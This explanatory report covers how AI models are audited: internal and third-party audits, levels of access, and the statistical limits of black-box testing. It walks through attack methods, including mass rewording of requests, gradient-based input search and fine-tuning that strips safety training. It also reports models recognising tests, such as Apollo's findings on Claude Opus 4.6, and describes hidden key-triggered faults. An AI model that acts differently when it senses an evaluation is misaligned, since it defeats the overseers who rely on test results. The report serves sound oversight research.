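# Company self-audits and independent audits of AI models: what an adequate audit requires

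## What an AI audit is and who carries it out

An AI audit checks an AI system, or the company that builds it, against stated claims or criteria and ends in a reasoned conclusion that other people can rely on. The companies that develop the most capable systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, do most of the testing themselves and choose what to publish. Outside organisations also test these systems, mostly through the products that any customer can use and sometimes with special access before release.

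An AI audit usually tests a model, a computer program that learned its behaviour from large amounts of data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Training adjusts the model's weights, billions of numbers that store what it learned and normally stay fixed afterwards. When someone types a question, the computer turns the text into numbers and combines them with the weights in many layers of arithmetic. The intermediate results, which differ from question to question, are called activations. Most customers don't see the weights or the activations. They use the model through a finished product or through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send text to the developer's computers and receive the answer. A product also includes other software, such as filters that block some requests, so the version in use can behave differently from the version in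 the laboratory.

### The parts of an audit

Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, define an audit as an independent evaluation of whether products and processes conform to applicable regulations, standards, plans and procedures. They take this definition from a software standard of the IEEE, the engineers' professional association. Accountants also specify whom the audit is for. BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* recommends an existing accountancy standard, ISAE 3000, which separates five roles: the party responsible for what is being examined, whoever measures it, whoever commissions the work, the practitioner who examines it, and the intended users of the conclusion. One party may hold two roles, as when a developer both owns a model and measures it. The audit itself has four parts: a claim or criterion, evidence, a conclusion,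 and a reader who relies on that conclusion.

An invented example shows how an audit differs from related activities. A company called Larch sells an assistant to hospitals and claims that it refuses at least 99% of requests for records of patients the user is not treating. An evaluation measures what the model does. Larch's testers send it 2,000 such requests, count 1,986 refusals and report a refusal rate of 99.3%.

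In red teaming, specialists act as attackers. Larch hires five for two weeks, and one of them discovers that asking for a "realistic example" of a discharge letter makes the assistant copy out a real patient's letter. This proves that the flaw exists but doesn't show how often the assistant would leak a letter in ordinary use, because the attackers picked the attempts they thought would work.

The auditor starts from the claim and checks whether the evidence supports it. At Larch, the auditor learns that the testers originally wrote 2,300 requests and set 300 aside as ambiguous. The assistant had refused only 240 of those 300. With them restored, it refused 2,226 of 2,300 requests, or 96.8%. The tested version is six weeks older than the one in the hospitals. Nobody told the manager who approved the release about the discharge letters. The auditor concludes that the evidence does not support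 the claim, explains why, and addresses the report to the hospitals.

Certification comes last. A certifying body checks Larch against a published standard and issues a certificate that a buyer can accept without reading any report. The certificate's value depends on the standard. If the standard requires only a written testing procedure, Larch can pass without fixing the leak.

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do on their own, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before release, and some observers took it for an auditor. METR replied in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had never meant to claim it had audited anything. A forum version of the post gives the reasons: METR had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and was neither allowed nor required to tell outsiders what it found, nobody had formally agreed that the findings would inform the decision to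 release, and METR lacked the access for a proper evaluation. METR published a report on the two models in March 2023, but it describes the work as informal pilots of an audit, or research collaborations, that gave no meaningful oversight. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) is similarly modest about outside tests, which it says supply additional evidence for claims about capabilities and safeguards.

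An audit covers far more than test scores can measure. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, lists questions for an audit in *Independent Evaluations* (2024): whether the system suits the setting where people will use it, whether the company's controls perform as it claims, where the data came from, and whether someone with enough authority who did not help build the system reviews it internally. Most of these questions concern the company, so an auditor cannot answer them by sending text to a model.

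### The safety team, the internal auditor and the outsider

The company that develops a model normally checks it first. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are the large developers, describes the usual procedure in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). An internal team tests whether the model has crossed a danger threshold, such as being able to give substantial help with building a biological weapon. If it has, the company adds safeguards and the team tests those too.

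The weakness of this arrangement is its incentives. Schuett (2023) points out in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that the people who evaluate a model during training are often the people developing it, and that they may play down a worrying result without noticing. The large developers have also promised to pause if their safeguards fall short. A pause would cost a great deal, so the staff involved have strong reasons to find the safeguards adequate. Management can also dissolve a safety team. According to commentator Alex Goryachev, who cites a Financial Times report of August 17, 2026, OpenAI dissolved the Preparedness team that had tested whether its models could aid a biological or cyber attack, and spread the work among other teams.

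Internal audit is meant to give the checker some distance from the work. Loosely, the term covers any audit by a developer's own staff. In corporate governance, as Schuett explains, it means a specific team that judges whether a company's risk management works and reports to the board of directors instead of the executives. Many listed companies organise this as "three lines". At Larch, the engineers who build the assistant would be the first line and own the risk, a risk team that advises and challenges them would be the second, and internal audit would be the third. If the chief risk officer told the board that leaks are rare, the head of internal audit would tell the board whether the method behind that claim is reliable.

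Boards need internal audit because most directors work part-time and know mainly what the executives tell them. Schuett's example is OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, after reportedly concluding that he had withheld information. Schuett concedes that nobody can say what an internal auditor would have changed. He also grants that internal audit slows decisions, that executives find informal ways to influence it, and that few people know both auditing and AI.

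Raji and colleagues, most of whom were at Google, still give the fullest description of how to carry out an audit. They divide the work into five stages and illustrate them with an imaginary photo-booth camera that takes a picture when it detects a smile.

1. **Scoping.** The auditors establish what the system is for, which of the company's principles apply and whom it might harm. They hardly touch the software.
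2. **Mapping.** They record who built what, interview the engineers and begin a list of the ways the system could fail, a technique from aerospace. People who smile differently, for instance because of autism or culture, might never trigger the camera.
3. **Artifact collection.** They gather the documents on the model and its data, and can make the engineers write any that are missing. Here they learn that 77.8% of the faces in the training data belong to people aged 45 or under.
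4. **Testing.** They feed the system inputs chosen to provoke the failures on the list, then rank each risk by likelihood and severity.
5. **Reflection.** They compare the results with the principles and agree repairs with the engineers, such as retraining on more varied faces. For a second imaginary product, which screens families for child abuse, the outcome may be to cancel the project.

Both products are fictional, so they illustrate the procedure but can't show how many faults it would catch. Auditors also judge the products against the company's own list of principles, so this kind of audit has the same omissions as that list.

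No AI developer seemed to have an internal audit function in the strict sense when Schuett wrote, judging by public information. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, found little evidence that any assurance yet covered company-wide governance or compliance with the developers' safety frameworks. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, urged Google DeepMind to set up independent auditing and appoint an executive risk officer, noting that it was unclear which internal body could halt a release without the executives' consent.

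Companies can also hire outsiders to do their internal audit. Gomez and colleagues describe how the British bank Monzo began with a fully outsourced team, moved to a mixed one and had brought most of the work in-house by 2024. They favour a mixed team for AI developers, in which an employee heads internal audit and decides what to examine, and outside specialists join for particular jobs. The company can then restrict its most secret material to employees. The drawbacks are more coordination and a risk that nobody is clearly responsible for the findings.

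An independent, or third-party, audit is carried out by people outside the developer whose selection, pay and right to publish do not depend on a favourable result. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) state that an internal audit function alone does not meet this standard. They expect specialist non-profits and companies, law and accounting firms, security testers and government bodies to do the work. Several of the co-authors work for organisations that assess AI models, so they have an interest in arguing for outside audits. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from a ten-member government network that includes the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union, also calls outside evaluators crucial to trusted adoption of AI.

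### Four questions about independence

"Outside" is a loose description of an auditor. Schuett counts METR as an external auditor because its staff do not belong to the developer. He notes that another group of researchers looks instead for a contract between the auditor and the developer, a test by which METR would count as internal. It is more useful to ask who selects the auditor, who pays, who sets the scope and who controls publication.

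Before a model is public, its developer decides who can access it and therefore who can audit it. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 METR evaluation reports as of September 2026. METR carried out 12 of these evaluations in partnership with the developer. The other three, done without company involvement, all cover DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download.

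OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers to pay every outside assessor, that some decline, and that no payment depends on the result. Brundage and colleagues welcome such a rule but think it insufficient, since an assessor may still expect future work or continued access to depend on pleasing the client. A later section covers hard evidence on this from other industries. METR takes no money for its evaluations. It is funded mainly by donations and refuses those from employees of the leading AI companies, but it accepts large amounts of free model use from the developers. This makes METR less dependent on them than a fee would, though a developer could still withdraw the free use. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund. Assessors would then depend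 less on any one client, though their money would still come from the industry.

Outsiders most easily overlook an audit's scope. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three kinds of outside work: confirming the developer's own tests, applying the assessor's own methods, and only lending the developer extra expertise. If Larch gives an auditor its 2,000 requests and asks it to confirm the result, the auditor will get 99.3% again and not learn of the other 300. A developer can have honest reasons for a narrow scope. When OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss, it wanted to know how dangerous a malicious user could make the model by retraining it. Few outsiders had the infrastructure for such an experiment, so OpenAI asked them to review its methods and results instead. They recommended changes, and OpenAI adopted some and explained why it rejected others. The review improved the experiment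 but could not have caught an error in how OpenAI ran it.

The published terms are most restrictive about publication. OpenAI's contract excerpts require an assessor to obtain written approval before publishing. They treat the outputs of unreleased models, the assessor's work product and the terms of the agreement as confidential. OpenAI says that it reviews for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it points to reports by METR and others that were published after such review. Those reports cannot show whether the approval requirement has ever prevented another from being published. METR began its report on GPT-5 by telling readers that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text, a condition it had accepted for no other report on its website.

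An auditor can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. METR took no fee for testing GPT-5 but still needed OpenAI's permission to publish. A good internal audit function is paid entirely by the company, but the board approves its plan of work and hears its findings even if the executives dislike them, though the public usually does not.

### Why neither side can simply be trusted

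A company's own staff can see more of a model than outside auditors can. Raji and colleagues observed in 2020 that outside auditors could study only a model's outputs, while trade secrecy protected its training data and earlier versions. Some developers have since given outsiders more access, but employees still know where to look and can work within the company's own security. They can also act earlier, while abandoning a product still costs little. A software industry group told the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) that firms would examine themselves less thoroughly if they had to publish their self-assessments. That is plausible, but an unpublished assessment, however frank, gives the public nothing to rely on. The NTIA concluded that self-assessment is a sensible starting point but unlikely to suffice.

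The first argument for outside auditors is that companies have a motive to judge their own models favourably. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* summarises a speech in which Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, objected to companies that "write their own tests and they grade themselves". Brundage and colleagues add that close-knit teams talk themselves out of their doubts, and that an auditor who has seen several developers can compare them. They also cite British and American government institutes that found safety problems in models before release, which the developers then fixed. Even the Frontier Model Forum accepts that outsiders bring fresh perspectives, though it insists that their work complements internal processes and cannot replace them.

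None of this helps if the outside audit is weak. Suppose an independent firm gets one week with Larch's assistant through the API. It sends 500 new requests, counts 497 refusals and reports that it found nothing to contradict the company's claim. The report is accurate, but the firm never learned of the ambiguous requests and never thought to ask for a sample discharge letter. If a hospital takes the report as proof that the assistant is safe and drops its own checks, it has what auditors call false assurance, and is worse off than if there had been no audit.

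An audit can miss real problems without anyone acting in bad faith, even when the auditors have wide access to documents. Gomez and colleagues give the example of the credit bureau Equifax, whose risk registers and incident policies were in good order in 2017 while known security holes went unrepaired, until attackers used them. More cynically, a company may want an audit mainly so that people see it has had one. Schuett mentions this worry about external audits and suspects that it applies to internal ones too.

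Knowing what the auditor did protects the reader of an audit, so the NTIA considers it critical to disclose an audit's scope and method. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the level of assurance for each conclusion and the conditions under which it holds, and they want the conclusion to lapse when those conditions change. A one-year certificate for Larch's assistant, for example, would have covered a version that the hospitals had already stopped using.

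## Levels of access to a model and what each allows

The independent firm that missed the leak in Larch's assistant spent a week with it and could send it requests and read the answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls this black-box access. Grey-box access adds some information from inside the model, and white-box access adds the rest, including the weights. Outside-the-box access is separate and covers material beyond the model itself, such as training data, code and the developer's own test results.

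Suppose Larch now announces a fix, and the assistant refuses any request for a "realistic example" of a discharge letter. The auditor suspects that the model memorised real letters during training and that the fix blocks only one way of asking for them.

### Black-box access

A black-box auditor chooses the inputs and studies the outputs. This access is enough to run a set of prepared questions, to attack the system by hand, or to have a program reword a request thousands of times and keep the versions that work best. The auditor can also develop attacks on a model whose weights are public and then try them on the model being audited. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers used an open model to develop several of the most effective attacks against GPT-4 and Claude 2.

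At Larch, the auditor asks for letters in 3,000 ways, such as a translation exercise or teaching material for junior doctors. Six replies contain letters that look real. The auditor can't tell whether the model invented them, because the patients could be from any hospital whose letters Larch has held. Even if a letter is real, it might have come from a hospital's live records, which the assistant can search, instead of from the model's weights, and the two faults need different repairs.

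### Grey-box access

A common form of grey-box access lets the auditor see the model's probabilities. A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time. It gives each possible next word a probability, then picks one, and a black-box auditor sees only the pick. Suppose an auditor asks for a harmful letter, and the model gives "Sorry" a 70% probability of being the first word and "Dear" 30%. A grey-box auditor can see the 30% risk after a single request, while a black-box auditor who asks once will probably see a refusal and move on. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that probabilities therefore give more precise results from fewer tests. A grey-box auditor may also see the safety filters' scores, which show whether the model refused or a filter blocked the response.

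For Larch, a hospital lends the auditor 200 old letters and writes 200 fictitious ones in the same style. With the record search switched off, the auditor gives the model the first half of each letter and notes the probability it assigns to the second half. For 31 of the real letters, that probability is far higher than for any fictitious one, so the model has almost certainly memorised them. But the test works only for letters the auditor already has, and it doesn't show whether an ordinary user could get the model to reproduce them.

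### White-box access

With white-box access, the auditor can use the model's internal calculations to search for failures. The auditor picks an output that the model should never produce, such as the opening of a memorised letter. A program then works backwards through the layers to calculate the gradient, which measures how much a small change to each number in the input would raise the probability of that output. It swaps in the words predicted to raise the probability most, tests them, keeps the best and repeats. The resulting input is often gibberish that no human attacker would have tried. This method works better with images than with text because a word, unlike a pixel, cannot be changed slightly. The auditor can avoid this problem by altering the activations directly instead of the text, which can expose faults that are hard to reach through any input.

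An auditor with white-box access can also read the model's activations. Casper and colleagues give the hypothetical example of testing whether a model panders to its users' politics. A black-box auditor can only collect answers and look for pandering. A white-box auditor can train a probe, a small program that predicts from the activations whether the user is liberal or conservative. If the probe fails, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics and so can't adapt to them. This is stronger evidence than many neutral answers, though a better probe might have succeeded.

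The third tool is fine-tuning, a short extra round of training. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but the underlying ability often remains. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which a small number of harmful examples undid almost all of a model's safety training. Larch's auditor fine-tunes a copy of the model to comply with every request, using examples that contain no patient letters. The copy writes out 140 letters that hospitals confirm as real. Larch's repair had hidden the letters without removing them from the weights. The auditor still doesn't know how they got there, how many more there are, or whether anyone at Larch knew about them.

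### Outside-the-box access

The auditor now searches Larch's training data and finds 12,000 letters from one hospital. The program that should have removed patients' names had skipped scanned documents. An engineer reported this in the spring, and a manager closed the report without acting on it. Larch has to delete the letters and retrain the model, and the hospital knows which patients to warn.

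Casper and colleagues describe how researchers doing searches of this kind found child-abuse material in widely used training datasets, where earlier users had missed it. Other documents save the auditor time. A developer's fine-tuning code may reflect weeks of adjustment that an auditor would otherwise have to repeat, and the developer's internal test results show which areas it has already covered. Brundage and colleagues add board minutes, incident reports, staff interviews and records of how the company used its computers to the list. They want this material partly because a company runs many models at once, so an accurate audit of the public product can still miss a riskier model that only employees use.

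Documents alone can't show how a model behaves. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, explain that the same training data can produce models that differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness, depending on other choices made in training. Even the full training procedure gives an auditor at best a clue to the model's behavior. For example, around 2017, one part of Facebook's formula for ranking posts gave emotional reactions five times the weight of a "like". An auditor who read the formula could have asked why, but the company discovered the harm only in 2019, when its data scientists found that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation.

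### Whether black-box access is enough

Casper and colleagues argue that rigorous audits need white-box and outside-the-box access. Their argument has five premises.

1. A model accepts so many possible inputs that auditors can test only a tiny fraction. They have to guess which ones matter, and they tend to miss failures that only an unusual input sets off.
2. One failure proves that a fault exists, but no finite number of clean answers proves that there is none, unless the auditor makes further assumptions.
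3. Black-box results can mislead. They depend on how the auditor words the questions, and a developer who knows the questions can train the model to answer those well while the fault remains.
4. Black-box tests don't explain a failure. A model's own account of its reasons is often wrong, and a developer who simply trains it on the failed examples may cure only the symptom.
5. White-box and outside-the-box methods help with all of these problems, and developers can allow them without much added risk of a leak.

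The first two premises are hard to dispute, and most of the disagreement is about the fifth. A white-box auditor can do everything a black-box auditor can, but experiments are needed to show how much more the extra tools find. A later section covers those experiments. Casper and colleagues grant that some black-box attacks on language models compete with white-box ones, and that people who write prompts by hand are among the most effective attackers. The second premise also partly applies to white-box auditors, because a gradient search can fail to find a fault that exists. Ruling a fault out would take a thorough understanding of the model's mechanisms, which they call an open challenge for large models. Their argument is a good case that auditors with more access will find more, but a weaker case that those auditors could certify a model as safe, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that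 deeper access is necessary but not sufficient.

Cen and Alur instead ask what is the least access that makes an audit meaningful, and they answer that it is black-box access to the finished model. Training data and documents are consistent with many possible models, so only tests of the finished one give direct evidence about what people will use. They compare such tests to crash-testing a car. Black-box tests also reveal few secrets and still work after the developer changes the model's design. The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, since Cen and Alur agree that black-box access is often insufficient and cannot reveal a developer's intentions. The papers differ on the default level of access, because Cen and Alur think the auditor should have a specific reason for each step beyond black-box access.

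To decide when there is such a reason, they treat the audit as a statistical test. The auditor writes the requirement as a quantity g, which is zero or less if the model f complies:

g(f) ≤ 0

For Larch, g(f) could be the share of improper requests that the assistant grants, minus the 1% that Larch's claim allows. The auditor must then decide whether to presume that Larch complies. If so, someone has to produce strong evidence that g(f) is above zero. If the auditor presumes that Larch doesn't comply, Larch has to produce strong evidence that g(f) is zero or less.

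The choice of presumption can reverse the verdict. The firm with one week of access found that the assistant granted 3 of 500 improper requests, or 0.6%. Under a presumption of compliance, Larch passes because nothing contradicts its claim. Under a presumption of non-compliance, it fails because an assistant that granted exactly 1% of such requests would do this well or better about 26% of the time, which is far too often to rule out that rate. The presumption also affects how much access a developer will offer, since a company presumed compliant does best by handing over as little as possible, while one presumed non-compliant has a reason to provide more.

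Cen and Alur think black-box access may be enough when a rule concerns only outcomes, as New York City's law on bias in hiring software does. They expect auditors will sometimes need more access for privacy questions, and Larch's memorised letters are one such case.

One of their arguments is weaker now that models often recognise tests. They wrote that AI suits black-box tests because human recruiters can pretend to be fair during an audit, whereas a model's test answers are guaranteed to match its behaviour in practice. In January 2026 Anthropic gave early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 to Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. According to Anthropic's report on the model, which Ivanov quotes in *igor ivanov's shortform*, Apollo found no egregious misbehaviour, but the model so often voiced awareness of being tested that Apollo thought it could learn little about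 the model's real tendencies without substantial further experiments.

In May, Apollo Research (2026) argued that outside evaluators need white-box access because a model may recognise a test without saying so in its output. With that access, an auditor could alter the activations linked to that recognition and see whether the behaviour changes. Apollo does this kind of work and several of its staff co-wrote the Casper paper, so it is hardly neutral, but the Opus 4.6 result appeared in the developer's own report.

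### Time, information and models without safety training

Labels such as "grey-box" are too coarse to describe an auditor's access in practice, and researchers define them differently. Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Charnock and colleagues classify access to this text as black-box, while Brundage and colleagues classify it as grey-box. Charnock and colleagues also count fine-tuning on the auditor's own data as grey-box, but Casper and colleagues count it as white-box.

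Charnock and colleagues therefore describe access to the model, information about it, and time separately. They combine these into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each of which adds to the one before.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries, chain of thought, versions saved during training, a version without safety training, filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the auditor's data, word probabilities, filter responses | Activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards any goal the auditor sets, direct access to the filters |
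| Information | Standing instructions to the model, topics left out of training, safeguards and how well they perform, statements about internal test results | How the developer ran its tests, settings for tools and data access | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal test reports, rules on staff access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

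A version without safety training, often called "helpful-only", matters because a refusal can hide an ability. If a model declines to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen, the auditor can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge. The helpful-only version will try to answer, and the result indicates what an attacker could get if the safeguards failed.

The time available limits what an auditor can do with any other form of access. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators who have one to three weeks can often find only the obvious weaknesses. They rely on existing tests and usually can't build new ones or repeat those that went wrong. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. But during a longer audit, the developer may change the model and leave the auditor with a version that nobody will use.

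More in one column can partly make up for less in another. Access to word probabilities, for example, saves time because the auditor needs fewer samples. But even the complete training data won't make a hidden trigger easy to find without white-box access, and detailed documents don't help much if the auditor has no time to read them. Charnock and colleagues based the levels partly on what companies already do and on their reading of the EU code. The levels are useful for comparing audits, but an audit at AL2 could still miss a fault like Larch's.

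### What auditors have received

Most outside evaluators have had less access than AL1 provides. In December 2025, Brundage and colleagues found that the majority had the same access as any customer. A few could query a model before its release, but rarely more than a few weeks before. Evaluators rarely if ever saw training data, model internals or even basic documents about training. Government institutes in the United States and Britain had deeper access, as did METR and Apollo Research in pilot projects. As far as Brundage and colleagues knew, even those pilots involved only queries, some internal documents, chains of thought, helpful-only versions, private assurances from the company and one staff interview.

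Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records the most extensive access OpenAI reported giving outside testers. The testers could use a model with its filters off and without safety training, and the longest continuous period of access was between two and three weeks.

Developers also made testing harder by setting low request limits, updating models mid-test, or switching to a weaker version without notice when their servers were busy. Companies often would not guarantee that they would keep the evaluators' questions out of training, and training on those questions would spoil them for future audits.

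Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have since given METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). This begins to address the worry about risky models that only employees use. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies did not keep anything important to its conclusions from being published. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise, from August to October 2026. A later section covers METR's six-day investigation at OpenAI.

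The time allowed for testing before a release has hardly changed. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the dates that developers and testers have published. METR did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one week in early 2025, and SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, had eight days with GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI said they would welcome outside evaluators into their companies, and a letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton listed conditions in response (The News International, *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access*, 2026). On December 6, Stan reported that AI companies had agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month (*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026). How useful these auditors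 are will depend heavily on what the companies show them. Researchers who probe models still risk losing access or facing legal threats (*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, 2026).

### Why developers limit access, and what the safeguards cost

The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to receive only the minimum information they need. It would protect weights and training data, and it expects assessors to show that they can handle confidential information before they receive any. Google went further when it lobbied the EU on the AI Act in 2021, asserting that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

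Theft of the weights would be the worst loss, because a thief could run the model without any of the developer's safeguards. Trade secrets can leak less visibly. Charnock and colleagues note that outsiders can infer details of a model's size and design from its word probabilities, and that an auditor who serves several developers may carry ideas from one to another. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. Training data and user logs may also contain personal information that privacy law protects.

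These dangers are real, but auditors may not be their main source. Casper and colleagues suggest that employees may be the greater risk to trade secrets, since rival companies constantly try to recruit them. But they concede that without new legal structures, a company may have less control over an outside auditor than over its own staff.

A restricted interface could in principle allow almost any white-box test without letting anyone copy the weights. The auditor sends instructions, the developer's computers run them on the model, and only the results come back. In practice, the auditor can run only what the interface supports, and nobody has yet built one that is flexible, complete and secure. Some harmless-looking results would let a clever auditor reconstruct the weights, so the developer has to be able to object to a request, and somebody has to settle the dispute. The developer may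 also see the tests and prepare its next model for them.

Auditors could instead work in a secure room at the company. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose more than 300 inspectors visit nuclear facilities. On site, an auditor can have full white-box access and get quick answers from staff. However, the auditor has to travel there and work under the developer's supervision, possibly with an escort and without a wireless connection for their own devices.

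Secure enclaves, sealed areas of a computer chip, could prevent the auditor from copying the model and the developer from seeing the tests. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with software from the non-profit OpenMined. Brundage and colleagues report that the trials covered only small systems that were not in public use. Enclaves also require all parties to be online at the same time.

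To protect patients' and users' personal data, a developer can let the auditor search a dataset without browsing it, or supply summaries in place of the records. The auditor then finds only what they thought to look for. Larch's auditor would have found the 12,000 letters this way only because the earlier tests had raised the suspicion. Companies can also divide secret material among several auditors, but then none of them may see how the pieces fit together.

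All these arrangements also need a confidentiality contract, which can affect what the public learns, as with OpenAI's right to approve reports. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), which summarises a Reuters investigation, Anthropic also sought control over what auditors published and acknowledged that it approved reports by new evaluators. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors read the full text and state publicly whether the company's cuts were reasonable, as METR has done for an Anthropic risk report. This gives readers an independent judgment of the cuts, though they still don't see the removed material.

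## Theory: what tests from outside can and cannot prove

Whatever access an auditor has, much of the evidence will be a sample of the model's answers. Larch's assistant receives far more requests than anyone could test, so the auditor has to infer how it handles the rest. If the sample is fair, the auditor can use simple statistics to estimate how reliable that inference is. The inference is much weaker if the tests differ from real use, if the auditor tests a different system from the one customers use, or if the model detects that it is being tested.

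### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of conversations. A randomly chosen conversation goes well with probability 1 − p, and n independent ones all go well with probability

(1 − p)^n

An auditor who has seen n clean tests wants to know how large p could still be. By convention, the auditor rules out any p that would have produced such a good result less than 5% of the time. The largest p that remains satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so

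p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate. Beyond a few dozen tests it is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The limit is 0.6% after 500 tests without a failure and 0.1% after 3,000. If the true rate were above this limit, a result with no failures would occur less than one time in twenty.

Whether that is good enough depends on the claim. Larch claims that its assistant refuses at least 99% of improper requests, and 299 refusals in a row would support this. But if a service handles 100 million conversations a day, its failure rate after 3,000 clean tests could still be 1 in 1,000, which is 100,000 failures a day. That may be tolerable if a failure is a clumsy sentence, but not if it is usable advice on making a weapon. The auditor needs 3 million clean tests to bring the limit down to 100 failures a day, and 300 million to bring it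 down to one, which is as many conversations as the service handles in three days.

By the same arithmetic, an auditor can easily miss a rare fault. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a fault that appears once in 1,000 tests. An auditor needs 2,996 tests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and 4,606 for a 99% chance. Skilled attackers may find it sooner because they choose promising requests, but if they find nothing, the formula doesn't apply to their work.

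The tests must also be independent. If an auditor writes 30 requests and tests each in 100 wordings, and the model treats all wordings of a request alike, the 3,000 results count as only 30 independent tests. The limit is then nearly 10%.

### When the tests differ from real use

The formula also assumes that the auditor draws tests from the same mix of conversations that the model will have in use. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car whose test data include very little snow. The car's good average is weak evidence of its safety for a customer in a snowy region, who drives in snow on nearly every trip. Another example is a chatbot that receives few abusive messages in testing but many from some of its users.

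Let ε be the share of tests in which a risky condition occurs and δ its share in real use. The chance that m tests all miss the condition is (1 − ε)^m. Suppose a model fails whenever a user mixes two languages, and never otherwise. Users mix languages in 1 test in 10,000 (ε = 0.0001) but in 1 real conversation in 20 (δ = 0.05). An auditor who runs 3,000 tests has a 74% chance of seeing no mixed-language request, and would then report a failure rate of at most 0.1%. The true rate is 5%, or 5 million failures a day at the large service.

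No cleverer analysis of the same tests can rescue the auditor. Imagine two models that answer identically except under the rare condition, where one of them fails. If no test meets the condition, the auditor has the same evidence about both and must give both the same verdict. Srivastava proves that, for any method of estimating the failure rate in use, the average error for at least one of the two models is at least

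(δL / 4) × (1 − ε)^m

where L is the difference between the model's failure rates with and without the condition. In the mixed-language example L is 1 and the error is at least 0.9 percentage points, nine times the limit that the auditor reported.

An auditor may do better by choosing each question based on earlier answers, but Srivastava shows that this doesn't always help, because a fault can be scattered among the possible inputs so that every question has the same small chance of hitting it. Such a fault is also rare in use, so it does less damage. The worst case is a fault that only the holder of a secret key can set off. Under standard assumptions in cryptography, no auditor with realistic computing power could find it by asking questions. Somebody would have to build such a fault deliberately, though, and there is no reason to expect faults that arise by accident in training to be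 so well hidden.

An auditor who knows about a risky condition can test it separately. Three thousand tests in snow without a failure give an upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate in snow. But each condition needs a new sample, and separate testing does not protect against conditions that nobody thought of.

An auditor can instead sample real use. Cen and Alur distinguish prospective audits, which examine a system before release or on hypothetical cases, from retrospective audits, which examine what it has already done. A random sample of last month's conversations contains risky conditions in their true proportions, so the 3/n bound applies. But any harm the audit finds has already happened, and next month's users may behave differently.

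Srivastava also calculates what white-box access adds. If the auditor trains a probe to detect the risky condition from the model's activations, the number of samples needed depends on how accurate the probe is instead of how rare the condition is in testing. But the calculation assumes that the auditor already has samples of real use, and anyone with those could estimate the failure rate without a probe by grading the answers. The result therefore supports access to real conversations more strongly than access to activations.

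### When the auditor and the customers reach different systems

So far we have assumed that the auditor tests the same system that people use, but the two can differ. At Larch, the tested version was six weeks older than the one in the hospitals, though nobody meant to deceive anyone. A developer might also give auditors a separate connection and forget to apply the deployed system's filters to it.

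If a dishonest developer can recognise which requests come from an auditor, it can answer them with a careful system and give everyone else a cheaper or more harmful one. The auditor's evidence is then accurate, but it describes a system that customers don't use, and running more tests doesn't help. Cen and Alur's argument for black-box access, that it gives direct evidence about what people will use, fails if there are two systems.

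Researchers have mostly studied this problem in programs that make decisions about people, such as whom to hire or lend to. In 2019, Aïvodji and colleagues introduced the term "fairwashing" for making an unfair system look fair. They were concerned with how companies explain their models. A company whose model is too complicated to read may give the auditor a simple set of rules that supposedly describes it. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) found that such rules can agree closely with the real model's decisions while looking significantly less unfair. The rules still agreed with the model for people whose data wasn't used to write them, and even agreed with other models. An auditor therefore can't treat a close match as proof that an explanation is honest.

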